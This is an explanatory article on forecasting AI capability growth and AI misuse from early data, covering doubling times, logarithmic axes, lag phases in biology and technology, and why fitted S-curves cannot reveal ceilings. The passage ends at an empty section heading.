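# Forecasting AI Capabilities and Misuse from Early Trends

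## What early data on AI show and what forecasters want from them

Forecasting from early trends means using the first few measurements of something to estimate how far it will grow. Epidemiologists do this in the opening weeks of an outbreak, and technology analysts do it for products that have barely reached the market. Researchers now do it for artificial intelligence because they want to know how capable AI systems will become and how much harm people will deliberately do with them. They often have only a handful of noisy data points.

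Early AI scores on a hard test can all fall near the bottom of the scale. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) tested the leading language models of the day on 2,500 very hard academic questions gathered from nearly 1,000 subject experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 2.7% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, and OpenAI's o1, the best on the full set, 8.0%. Two models without image input scored 8.5% and 13.4% on the text questions alone.

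By October 2025 the best systems had risen to about 25%, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2%, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model could use tools in that last test, and Artificial Analysis had used its own set-up, so part of the final jump may come from the change in conditions. The climb from 8% to 53% is far too big for such differences to explain.

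Scores started out flat partly because of how the test-makers chose questions. They tried each one on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, and human reviewers chose from those, so any model of that generation was bound to score badly. Phan and colleagues warned that small movements near zero were weak evidence of progress, but they also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Their own table of scores could not have supported that guess, which they based on other tests where scores had quickly gone from near zero to near perfect.

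### Growth rates, doubling times and the logarithmic axis

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity at successive dates. Its growth rate, written *r*, is the proportional increase per unit of time. When *r* stays constant the growth is exponential, and a quantity that starts at $N_0$ follows

$$N(t) = N_0 e^{rt}.$$

The doubling time *T* is the time the quantity takes to double. Putting $N(T) = 2N_0$ into the formula gives $e^{rT} = 2$, and therefore

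$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{r} \approx \frac{0.693}{r}.$$

A quantity that grows 10% a month, compounded continuously, doubles in just under seven months. If the doubling time is *T* months, the yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power 12/*T*, which is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and exactly 8 for four months. After three years, a quantity that doubles every seven months has grown about 35-fold, and one that doubles every four months has grown 512-fold.

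*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the yearly growth for a seven-month doubling time as over 200%. This means slightly more than tripling each year, though it is easy to misread as doubling, which is growth of 100%. The paper extends the trend to systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The multiplication is correct, but "times more capable" only has meaning in terms of the measure that doubled. If that measure is the length of tasks AI systems can complete, the forecast is that they will complete longer tasks.

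Real estimates of doubling times are uncertain, and compounding magnifies the uncertainty. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, meaning the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model is predicted to complete half the time. It estimates that the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. These rates correspond to growth of about 3.6, 6.9 and 17 times a year. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, which alone lowers the yearly factor from 3.6 to 3.3. The confidence interval around the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of between 4.8 and 10.6 times a year, or between 23 and 113 times over two years.

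A doubling time can be computed even for a quantity that cannot keep doubling. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% in early 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026, doubling about every seven months on average. One more doubling would take them to 148%, above the maximum possible score, so their growth has to slow however fast the underlying ability grows. This is one reason forecasters prefer measures without a built-in maximum, such as task length.

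Much of the confusion about slow starts comes from the vertical axis. An ordinary axis gives equal space to equal differences, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 101 to 102. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, and the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 200. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula shows what this does to the curve:

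$$\ln N(t) = \ln N_0 + rt.$$

That is a straight line with slope *r*. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months for three years, plotted on a chart whose top edge marks the final value.

| Month | Value | Height on an ordinary axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 12 | 8 | 1.6% | 33% |
| 24 | 64 | 12.5% | 67% |
| 36 | 512 | 100% | 100% |

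The growth rate is constant, but on the ordinary axis the line looks almost flat for two years and then rises steeply. Each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones combined, so the most recent growth always looks the steepest.

The apparent bend is also an artifact of where the chart ends. If the chart ended at month 24, with 64 as the top edge, the value at month 12 would sit at 12.5% of the height. The line would look flat for one year instead of two, and the "takeoff" would appear a year earlier. Someone who looks at an ordinary chart of exponential growth will therefore nearly always conclude that things took off recently, whenever they look. A logarithmic axis is better for judging whether growth has sped up or slowed down, because a real change in the growth rate shows up as a change of slope.

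A logarithmic scale cannot show a month with no recorded incidents, because zero has no logarithm. This is a problem for young data series on rare events. Large errors can also look like small deviations from the trend line, because a factor of two takes up little room on a chart that spans a factor of a thousand.

### From capability to reported misuse

The data series discussed so far are all capability series, which track what AI systems can do under test. A tester picks the tasks, runs the model and records the result. That result may be a poor guide to real work, but it comes from a deliberate measurement.

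Data on misuse are produced differently from data on capabilities. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. It describes a "Misuse Chain" in which somebody acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm by some route, and others respond. Dividing the chain into smaller steps helps when interpreting data. A capability has to exist. Somebody has to have access to it, intend harm and make an attempt, and the attempt has to succeed. Then someone has to notice, work out that AI was involved, and report it to whoever is counting cases. Most of what is publicly known about AI misuse comes from these last three steps.

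Each link can change independently because it depends on different things. The ability to design a new toxin does harm only if the person can also get the ingredients and make it, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, and an automated propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look authentic. A model could get much better at either task while the number of successful cases stays near zero because people lack these other inputs. Access can also change suddenly with no change in capability. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

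A little algebra shows what this does to a trend. Suppose people make *A* attempts a month, a share *s* of them succeed, someone detects a share *d* of the successes, and a share *p* of the detected cases reaches the public record. (Some reports concern failed attempts, which this sketch ignores.) The number of reports is then

$$R = A \times s \times d \times p,$$

and because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the growth rate of reports is the sum of the four separate growth rates. If attempts double every year while the share detected halves every year, perhaps because fakes are getting harder to spot, the count of reports stays flat. If attempts hold steady and the share reported doubles, the count doubles although nothing has happened in the world except better record-keeping. That second effect has a limit, since a share cannot exceed 100%. A reporting rate of 10% can double three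 times and then it is nearly used up. Over a short early series, though, three doublings may be the entire trend.

In some areas, AI capabilities have already grown without a visible matching growth in misuse or harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that in experiments AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content, while real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. It also found many documented cases of AI being used for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. In cybersecurity, the 2025 article by Bengio and colleagues cites a study in which leading models' success rate at reproducing known software vulnerabilities with a working exploit, in a single attempt, rose from below 10% to almost 30%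 within the year. These results show a steep rise in capability, but they don't count attacks, and the number of victims can't be inferred from them.

The same gap exists for AI's effects in general. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old delays are a poor default for software. Forecasters cannot work out from the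 capability series how long any delay will last.

### Three questions, and who is waiting for answers

Forecasters ask of a young series whether it is growing, how fast, and where it will stop. Early data answer these unequally well.

The easiest question to settle is whether something is growing, except at the very bottom of a scale, where noise is as large as the signal. A flat stretch there may also be a lag phase, an initial period of little or no growth in a process that will grow later.

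Estimating the speed of progress takes more data, and the estimate depends heavily on the earliest and least reliable points. For Humanity's Last Exam, Bengio and colleagues put the best score at the start of 2025 at about 5%, while the test's own paper puts it at 8%. The best score roughly nine months later was 25%, which implies a doubling time of about four months from the first baseline and about five and a half from the second. That three-point difference in the starting value changes the implied growth from more than eightfold a year to about four and a half times. The estimate also depends on which tasks are tested. When METR revised its set of test tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

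Where growth will stop is by far the hardest of the three, because an exponential and the lower part of an S-shaped curve look alike. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data. The curve matches the data more closely than an exponential does, but it has more adjustable parameters, which make a close match easier to get. Bengio and colleagues, who surveyed the field for governments, thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

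Sarma and colleagues name governments, AI laboratories, investors and research funders as groups that have to act before these questions are settled. The 2026 safety report says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Acting early risks locking in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. A quantity that doubles every four months will grow eightfold while a government spends a year gathering evidence, and any response that takes years to build will arrive later still. Sarma and colleagues give the examples of unemployment insurance and retraining programmes, which need years of legislative and administrative work before the first displaced worker can use them.

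Premature rules also do harm, though it is harder to see. They can favour large incumbents over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI, and prevent an unknowable amount of research. Sarma and colleagues also note that a big enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Still, they reject waiting for experts to agree, because the disagreement may last until events settle it.

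How useful early data are depends on the decision. Training people to test AI systems is useful under nearly any forecast, and evidence that capabilities are growing at all is probably enough to justify it. A safety requirement that only makes sense if dangerous systems are two years away requires a decent estimate of how fast capabilities are growing. A thirty-year investment that assumes a plateau depends on whether growth will level off, which is the hardest thing to predict from early data. For the decisions in between, Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing in advance some observable developments that would force a rethink, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. They are wary of making the response automatic. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and none of those milestones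 alone changed policy much.

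## Lag phases and other reasons growth seems to start late

A flat stretch at the start of a data series sometimes means that growth has not begun. Microbiologists call this delay a lag phase and have known about it for more than a century. Epidemics, biological invasions and new technologies also tend to start slowly, but often for different reasons, and sometimes the records show a delay that did not happen.

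### The lag phase in bacteria

When a microbiologist moves bacteria into fresh broth, their numbers often stay level for a while. *A leader cell triggers end of lag phase* describes the cells as active during this time but not dividing. They switch genes on and off and make the proteins they need to take up nutrients from the broth. *Microbial lag phase can be indicative of, or independent from, cellular stress* cites changes in the activity of 1,119 genes within four minutes of the move. This acclimatisation requires no mutation.

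Even in a bacterial culture, the length of the lag depends on what one measures. *Promoter activity dynamics in the lag phase of Escherichia coli* divides the lag into two parts, because the culture starts to gain mass before the number of cells starts to rise. Measuring mass therefore gives a shorter lag than counting cells.

A bacterial lag looks flat even on a logarithmic axis, because the growth rate really is close to zero. Zwietering, Jongenburger and colleagues (1990), in *Modeling of the Bacterial Growth Curve*, compared several formulas for the whole curve from lag to ceiling. They found that one with three parameters, the modified Gompertz curve, was usually good enough:

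$$y(t) = A\exp\left\{-\exp\left[\frac{m e}{A}(\lambda - t) + 1\right]\right\}.$$

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the population relative to its starting size, $\ln(N/N_0)$, and *e* is about 2.718. *A* is the ceiling that *y* approaches, so the population levels off at $e^A$ times its starting size. The maximum growth rate, *m*, is the slope at the inflection point, where the curve is steepest. The lag, λ, is the time at which the tangent to the curve at that point crosses *y* = 0.

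The ordinary Gompertz curve is $y = a\exp[-\exp(b - ct)]$, in which *b* and *c* have no biological meaning. *Modeling of the Microbial Quality of Food* (Zwietering, 1993), a thesis that reprints the study, shows how to replace them. The inflection point, where the second derivative is zero, is at $t = b/c$, and the curve there has height $a/e$ and slope $ac/e$. The tangent at that point crosses zero at $(b-1)/c$. Writing *A* for *a*, *m* for $ac/e$ and λ for $(b-1)/c$, and solving for *b* and *c*, gives the modified formula.

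Suppose a culture can grow ten-thousandfold (*A* ≈ 9.2), with a maximum growth rate of 0.5 per hour and a lag of five hours. Its growth is fastest at about 11.8 hours. By the formula, the population is already about 1.8 times its starting size at five hours, when the lag nominally ends. The culture therefore grows during the lag, which is defined as how long it would have to stay at its starting size if it then switched immediately to its maximum growth rate.

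Zwietering tested the Gompertz curve on 40 cultures of *Lactobacillus plantarum*, a bacterium found in food, grown at 6 to 43 °C. In 38 of them, adding a fourth parameter to the curve's three did not improve the fit enough to justify it. The same was true in only 17 cultures for the logistic curve, which is also S-shaped and has three parameters. The Gompertz curve did worse on some other species, and a fourth parameter was justified in all four cultures of *Enterobacter agglomerans*.

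Forecasters who use this curve cannot measure the lag properly until growth has passed its fastest point, because the lag depends on the steepest slope. They can fit the curve earlier and get a value for λ, but that value depends on guesses about *A* and *m*. Even with complete data, the Gompertz curve sometimes fits well with a negative lag, which has no physical meaning, as Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Lag Time in Microbial Growth* notes.

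### Early outbreaks that die out

An epidemic can start late because the first chains of infection die out by chance. In the simplest model, called a birth-death process, each infected person infects others at one constant rate and recovers at another. The ratio of the two rates is the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, which is also the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The next thing that happens to a lone case is an infection with probability $R_0/(R_0+1)$ or a recovery with probability $1/(R_0+1)$. A recovery ends the chain. An infection leaves two cases, and the chains from both must then die out. If *q* is the probability that a chain from one case dies out,

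$$q = \frac{1}{R_0+1} + \frac{R_0}{R_0+1}\,q^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and $1/R_0$, and the second applies when $R_0$ is above 1. *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models* credits this result to Whittle in 1955 and gives $(1/R_0)^n$ as the chance that the chains of infection from *n* initial cases all die out. If $R_0$ is 2, half of all single introductions fail, and five all fail about 3% of the time. The formula requires that there are plenty of people left to infect and that the chains do not affect one another, according to *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*

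Outbreaks of real diseases can die out more often than this. In simulations of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* found that 77.8% of outbreaks died out. The simple formula gives that rate only if $R_0$ is about 1.3. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimated an early $R_0$ of 2.33, which implies that 43% die out. Uneven transmission probably explains much of the gap, since outbreaks die out more easily when most people infect nobody and a few infect many.

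At a failure rate of 77.8%, one introduction in four or five leads to sustained spread. If the virus arrived once a month, the average wait would be four and a half months, but about one time in twenty it would be more than a year. Two places with the same virus and the same exposure could therefore have very different delays before sustained spread begins. Failed outbreaks would also be easy to miss, because in the simulations they averaged only 2.06 infections and 0.10 hospital admissions. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* cites cases in France and California in December 2019 and January 2020 that did not lead to sustained spread.

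### Species that wait for decades

Ecologists have reported much longer delays. Ingo Kowarik compared when people first grew foreign trees and shrubs with when someone first recorded them in the wild. Brändle and Brandl (2012), in *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation*, reanalysed his data on 53 species in Brandenburg, the region around Berlin. The lags ranged from 29 years for black cherry to 415 years for peach. According to Daehler (2009), in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, Kowarik's averages were 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs.

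Daehler found far shorter lags in a place where people were watching for spread. From about 1920, the botanist Harold Lyon and his successors planted hundreds of foreign species in a valley in Hawaii and searched each year for any that were spreading. Of the 23 that became pests, the woody ones took 14 years on average to start spreading, and the two herbaceous ones took 4 and 6 years. None started between year 23 and year 89. Hawaii's warm climate and the suitable wild land next to the plantings may explain some of the difference from Germany, but the annual searches would also have caught early spread that an occasional plant collector could miss for decades.

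Researchers disagree about how common lags are among invading plants. Larkin (2012) found them in 77% of 257 sets of plant records from the American upper Midwest, with an average length of 47 years. Robeck, Essl and colleagues, in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, allowed for changes in collecting effort and found lags in only about a third of more than 5,700 cases worldwide. These lags averaged about 40 years, and the longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple in Britain. Robeck and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers overcounted lags because some researchers fitted curves to running totals of records.

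Of 1,292 plant species that had settled in more than one region, 12% lagged everywhere, 30% lagged nowhere, and 58% lagged in some regions but not in others. So for most plants, a long lag in one region is little help in predicting what will happen in another.

Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Population growth lags in introduced species*, tried to separate two kinds of lag that ecologists often lump together. An "inherent lag" is the slow-looking start of ordinary exponential growth. A "prolonged lag" is a period in which a population grows more slowly than its biology allows before it speeds up. They calculated how fast each of 36 populations of introduced hoofed animals could have grown, based on lifespan, breeding age and number of young. Reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska went from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.47 years when the shortest predicted doubling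 time was 2.40, so they had little or no prolonged lag. One herd of sika deer in the United States took 42 years to go from 5 to 300, doubling every 7.11 years against a predicted 2.33.

By this method, 17 of the 36 populations had a prolonged lag. But 28 of the studies behind the data had only two counts, one at the start and one later. At its maximum growth rate, the sika deer population would have taken about 14 years to reach its second count. With only two counts, we can't tell whether it stayed flat for 28 years and then grew quickly, or grew slowly throughout.

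When a real delay ends, the cause is sometimes easy to identify afterwards. Kelly and colleagues describe how the heath banksia, a fire-adapted shrub, stayed scarce in South Africa for over 40 years until several fires let it spread. Coutts and Bennett (2018), in *Invasion lags*, warn that ecologists have identified most such causes only in hindsight, from historical narratives. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, concludes that years of steady behaviour can be a poor guide to what an invader will do next, and urges managers to treat every introduced species as potentially harmful.

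### The formative phase of a technology

New technologies have a slow period too. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, call it the formative phase, following earlier work by Wilson and Arnulf Grubler. This is the early stage when the conditions form for a technology to establish itself in the market. Engineers try out competing designs, firms enter, and suppliers and regulations emerge. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, found that companies often built many small units for a long time before building larger ones.

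Bento and Wilson measured the lag phase for 16 energy technologies, from when companies first sold a technology in a continuing series to when 2.5% of potential users had adopted it. The phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for a method of oil refining to 85 for stationary steam engines. It was shorter for technologies that fitted into existing systems. Wind turbines could feed an existing grid, while steam engines needed new infrastructure and new ways of working.

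These durations depend heavily on the starting date. Wind power took 15 years by the preferred measure but 115 by the longest, because inventors first used it in the 1890s and Danish firms began continuous commercial production almost a century later. All 16 technologies also succeeded, so the average doesn't show how many slow starters never grow.

A formative phase is not necessarily a lag in the bacterial sense, either, because a technology can grow at a constant rate from the first day and still take a long time to spread if it starts with few users. For example, a technology that begins with 0.01% of its potential users needs eight doublings to reach 2.5%. If that takes 22 years, its users have doubled every two years and nine months.

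### True, apparent and threshold lags

People use the word "lag" for at least three different situations, and a forecaster should react differently to each.

In a **true lag**, growth has not begun. The bacteria have not started to divide, or no fire has released the banksia's seeds. An epidemic is also in a true lag until an introduced case happens to spread, although this delay is due to chance rather than preparation.

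In an **apparent lag**, growth has started but is too small for anyone to detect or report, so the delay exists only in the record. What ecologists call an inherent lag becomes an apparent lag when nobody notices the population until it reaches a certain size.

In a **threshold lag**, an input rises steadily, but the outcome appears only once the input reaches a minimum level. For example, solar panels might get 10% cheaper every year, but hardly anybody buys them until their power costs less than local electricity. A biological version is the Allee effect, in which animals survive or breed less well when there are few of them, for instance because they cannot find mates. *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island* suggests that this effect partly explains why a beetle that arrived at one site in 1913 had not spread beyond it by 1939, although it was abundant there.

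The total cell count over time is often not enough to distinguish a real lag from early growth hidden by dead cells. One team thought that many of the cells in its bacterial cultures were dead, so that growth among the living ones barely showed at first, and called the slow start an "apparent lag time". Zwietering replied that an ordinary lag in a fully living culture would explain the same results. Counting the living cells separately would have settled the question.

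The best evidence on whether a lag was only apparent comes from re-examining the quiet period more closely. *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* tested stored samples and found the virus in the city six to eight weeks before hospitals filled up. Without complete viral genomes, the researchers could not tell whether those early cases had seeded the later wave. If they had, the quiet period was an apparent lag, but if those chains of infection died out and a later arrival started the wave, part of it was a true lag.

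A forecaster also needs to know whether detection changed. For COVID-19 in mainland China, *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimated that the share of cases that were reported rose from 3.5% before 19 January 2020 to 36.6% afterwards. That change alone would multiply reported cases by about ten, as much as if the epidemic had doubled three or four times.

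In a true lag, the growth rate should stay near zero and then rise, even when the thing being counted is common enough to measure reliably. If the rise follows a known event, such as a fire, comparing places with and without the event helps establish the cause.

Identifying a threshold lag requires measuring the input as well as the outcome, ideally in several places. If adoption takes off at about the same price everywhere, but in different years, a threshold is a good explanation. Experiments provide better evidence, and Daehler describes one in which ecologists released insect populations of different sizes. A strong Allee effect would have held back the small groups. The small groups did take longer to reach any given size, but growth in all the groups was consistent with an ordinary exponential, so the delay came only from starting smaller.

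### A worked example of an apparent lag

Suppose that 2 incidents of some new kind of misuse happen each month, that the number doubles every 6 months, and that 1% of incidents reach a public record. After *t* months the expected number of reports per month is

$$R(t) = 0.01 \times 2 \times 2^{t/6} = 0.02 \times 2^{t/6}.$$

For this to reach one report a month, $2^{t/6}$ has to equal 50. That takes $\log_2 50 \approx 5.64$ doublings, and at six months each,

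$$t = 6\log_2 50 \approx 33.9 \text{ months}.$$

Reports reach an average of one a month only after about 34 months, when there are already 100 actual incidents a month and about 850 have happened in total. The table also shows the chance that no incident has been reported yet, assuming that each has an independent 1% chance of being reported and that incidents occur at random around the trend.

| Month | Real incidents per month | Expected reports per month | Chance of no reports so far |
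|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 12 | 8 | 0.08 | 60% |
| 24 | 32 | 0.32 | 7% |
| 34 | about 100 | about 1 | under 0.1% |
| 48 | 512 | about 5 | practically zero |

The first report will probably arrive long before month 34, most likely in the second year. But one report in month 14 and another in month 22 look like isolated oddities. Reports become regular in the third year and then increase fivefold over the next fourteen months, so a reader of the record would probably date the start of the problem to the third year, even though the growth rate never changed.

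Real reporting shares can be lower than 1%. *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* estimated that early detected cases of the Alpha variant of COVID-19 made up 0.48% of infections. Detection required both a test and genetic sequencing.

The delay is proportional to the doubling time but depends only on the logarithm of the reporting share. Halving the reporting share to 0.5% adds one doubling time, or six months, and raising it tenfold to 10% cuts the delay from 34 months to 14. Halving the doubling time to three months cuts the delay from 34 months to 17. The weaker dependence on the reporting share is helpful because it is usually the harder of the two to estimate.

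### Possible examples in AI

All three kinds of lag could occur in AI. The following examples illustrate how, but they are not established findings. A fraud ring that gets a new model may spend months building tools, fake accounts and payment routes around it before trying to deceive anyone. Fraud with that model would be in a true lag during those months. Scams with cloned voices could show an apparent lag if most victims never realise that the voice was artificial, and the early record of deepfake incidents may miss cases for the same reason.

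Long software projects may show a threshold lag. Suppose a project has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and the AI system cannot correct its mistakes. A system that gets 90% of steps right will finish about one project in 38,000. At 99% it will finish 37% of them, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Each of these improvements cuts the error rate tenfold, but someone who counted only finished projects would see almost no progress until the system got close to 99% of steps right.

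## S-shaped curves and why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Growth eventually stops, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect or a product runs out of new buyers. It often follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that accelerates and then slows towards a ceiling. Many forecasters have tried to predict the ceiling by fitting a sigmoid to the first few data points, mostly with poor results, because the early part of the curve contains almost no information about where it will end.

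### The logistic curve

The commonest sigmoid is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right).$$

Here *y* is the growing quantity and *L* is its ceiling. The growth term, *ky*, would by itself produce exponential growth at rate *k*. The damping term, $1 - y/L$, is the unused fraction of the ceiling. In an epidemic where people mix at random, it is the share of people who have not caught the disease. Once half the population has caught it, half the people an infected person meets can no longer catch it, so each infected person passes it on at half the original rate.

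Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate *r* at any moment:

$$r = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right).$$

The proportional growth rate is 99% of *k* when *y* is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at half. The absolute speed of growth, *dy/dt*, rises at first because *y* itself keeps getting bigger. It is proportional to $y(1 - y/L)$, which is zero at *y* = 0 and *y* = *L* and largest halfway between, so the inflection point is at *L*/2.

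To get *y* as a function of time, one moves everything containing *y* to the left side and splits the fraction in two:

$$\left(\frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{L-y}\right)dy = k\,dt, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{y}{L-y} = kt + \text{constant}.$$

With a starting value of $y_0$, this becomes

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + \left(\dfrac{L}{y_0} - 1\right)e^{-kt}}.$$

The curve reaches its inflection point, *y* = *L*/2, at $t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln(L/y_0 - 1)$. Because of the logarithm, doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by only about one doubling time, and a tenfold higher ceiling delays it by a little over three.

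The Gompertz curve, which the microbiologists applied to the logarithm of a population, can also describe a quantity directly. Its equation is $dy/dt = c\,y\ln(L/y)$, and its relative growth rate falls noticeably from the start. Between 1% and 10% of the ceiling, a logistic curve loses about a tenth of its relative growth rate, while a Gompertz curve loses half. The Gompertz curve also reaches its inflection point earlier, at *L*/*e*, or about 37% of the ceiling. *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) describes a wider family of curves with an inflection point at $\left(\frac{q}{1+q}\right)^q$ of the ceiling. This fraction is one half when the shape parameter *q* is 1, which gives the logistic curve, and falls towards the Gompertz value as *q* increases. So even someone who knew that growth had just peaked, at 50 units, would have to choose between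 a ceiling of 100 (logistic) and one of 136 (Gompertz).

### What early measurements can and cannot pin down

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why forecasts based on sigmoids fail so often. Sigmoids tend to fit past data very well but predict later data poorly unless the measurements already span the inflection point. Early measurements are good for estimating the growth rate *k* but almost useless for estimating the ceiling *L*.

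Their clearest case replaces the logistic damping term with one that starts late:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\,\min\left(1,\; 2 - \frac{2y}{L}\right).$$

While *y* is below *L*/2, the second expression in the brackets is greater than 1, so the minimum is 1 and growth is purely exponential. Above *L*/2, the minimum falls linearly with *y*, reaching zero at the ceiling. Two such curves with the same starting value and the same *k*, but with ceilings of 100 and 1,000, are therefore identical until *y* reaches 50. No measurements up to that point, however precise or frequent, could tell them apart.

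Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available data cannot determine the parameter even in principle. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) formally defines a quantity as identifiable if different values of it always produce different probability distributions of observations. Early data do set a lower limit on the ceiling, because the ceiling must be above anything already observed. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, which analyses simulated measurements of growing cell clusters, calls such a ceiling "one-sided identifiable".

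Armstrong's essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, which led to the paper, shows how something like damping with a sudden start could occur in a real market. The first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts. If they behave differently from everyone else, and the product spreads differently among them, early sales contain no information about how many ordinary people will eventually buy it. Armstrong also plotted curves with several other damping terms, all matched at the start, and they later diverged widely. A forecaster has to guess both the form and the strength of the damping while it has hardly any effect.

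The problem is less severe if the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic, because three exact measurements then determine all three parameters. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* shows that perfect data on new cases would also determine the ceiling of a more general logistic model. Real measurements contain errors, so *Think before you fit* (2025) separates what can be learned in principle from what can be learned in practice. It warns that weakly identifiable parameters can undermine predictions beyond the range of the data.

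The logistic formula shows how weak the signal is. If the starting value is known, a 1% increase in each parameter changes *y* by roughly the following percentages:

$$\text{for } k:\; kt\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{for } L:\; \frac{y}{L}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right).$$

When *y* is at 5% of the ceiling *L*, raising the ceiling by 20% raises the measurement by less than 1%. Raising the growth rate *k* by only 1% raises it by about 3% after about five doublings. The effect of *k* is proportional to $1 - y/L$, which shrinks as the curve climbs, and the effect of the ceiling is proportional to $y/L$, which grows. These two factors are equal at the inflection point. Measurements below that point therefore mostly reflect the growth rate, and those well above it mostly reflect the ceiling.

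Late data can reveal the ceiling but not the growth rate, the reverse of the problem with early data. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* proves that, in its model of randomly fluctuating growth, the spread of sizes in a settled population determines the ceiling but contains no information about the growth rate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* found both problems in simulated data based on a recovering coral reef. Early and middle measurements alone left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings, while middle and late measurements alone could not separate the growth rate from the starting size.

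### Two ceilings and 10% noise

Suppose two logistic curves both start at 1 and have a *k* of ln 2, so that each would double every period without damping. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. The last column of the table shows a third curve, also with a ceiling of 1,000 but with a *k* about 7% lower.

| Period | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000, same *k* | Ceiling 1,000, *k* 7% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
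| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 56.4 | 113.6 | 83.2 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 506 | 385 |

After three periods, the first two curves are about 6% apart. If measurements have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 10%, someone guessing the curve from a single reading would be right only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. After five periods the gap is 27%, and the guess would be right about 88% of the time. Reaching that accuracy in period three would require averaging around 15 independent readings. Averaging would not help if all the readings shared the same error, for example because they came from the same flawed test.

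This comparison makes forecasting look too easy because it assumes that the forecaster already knows *k*. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate *k* from the same data, and a slightly wrong growth rate can hide a tenfold difference in the ceiling. The third curve passes through the same point as the first in period five and is never more than about 8% below it before then. With 10% noise, one reading per period would give very little reason to prefer either curve. By period ten, the first has almost levelled off at 91, while the third has reached 385 and is still growing fast.

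### How fitted curves go wrong

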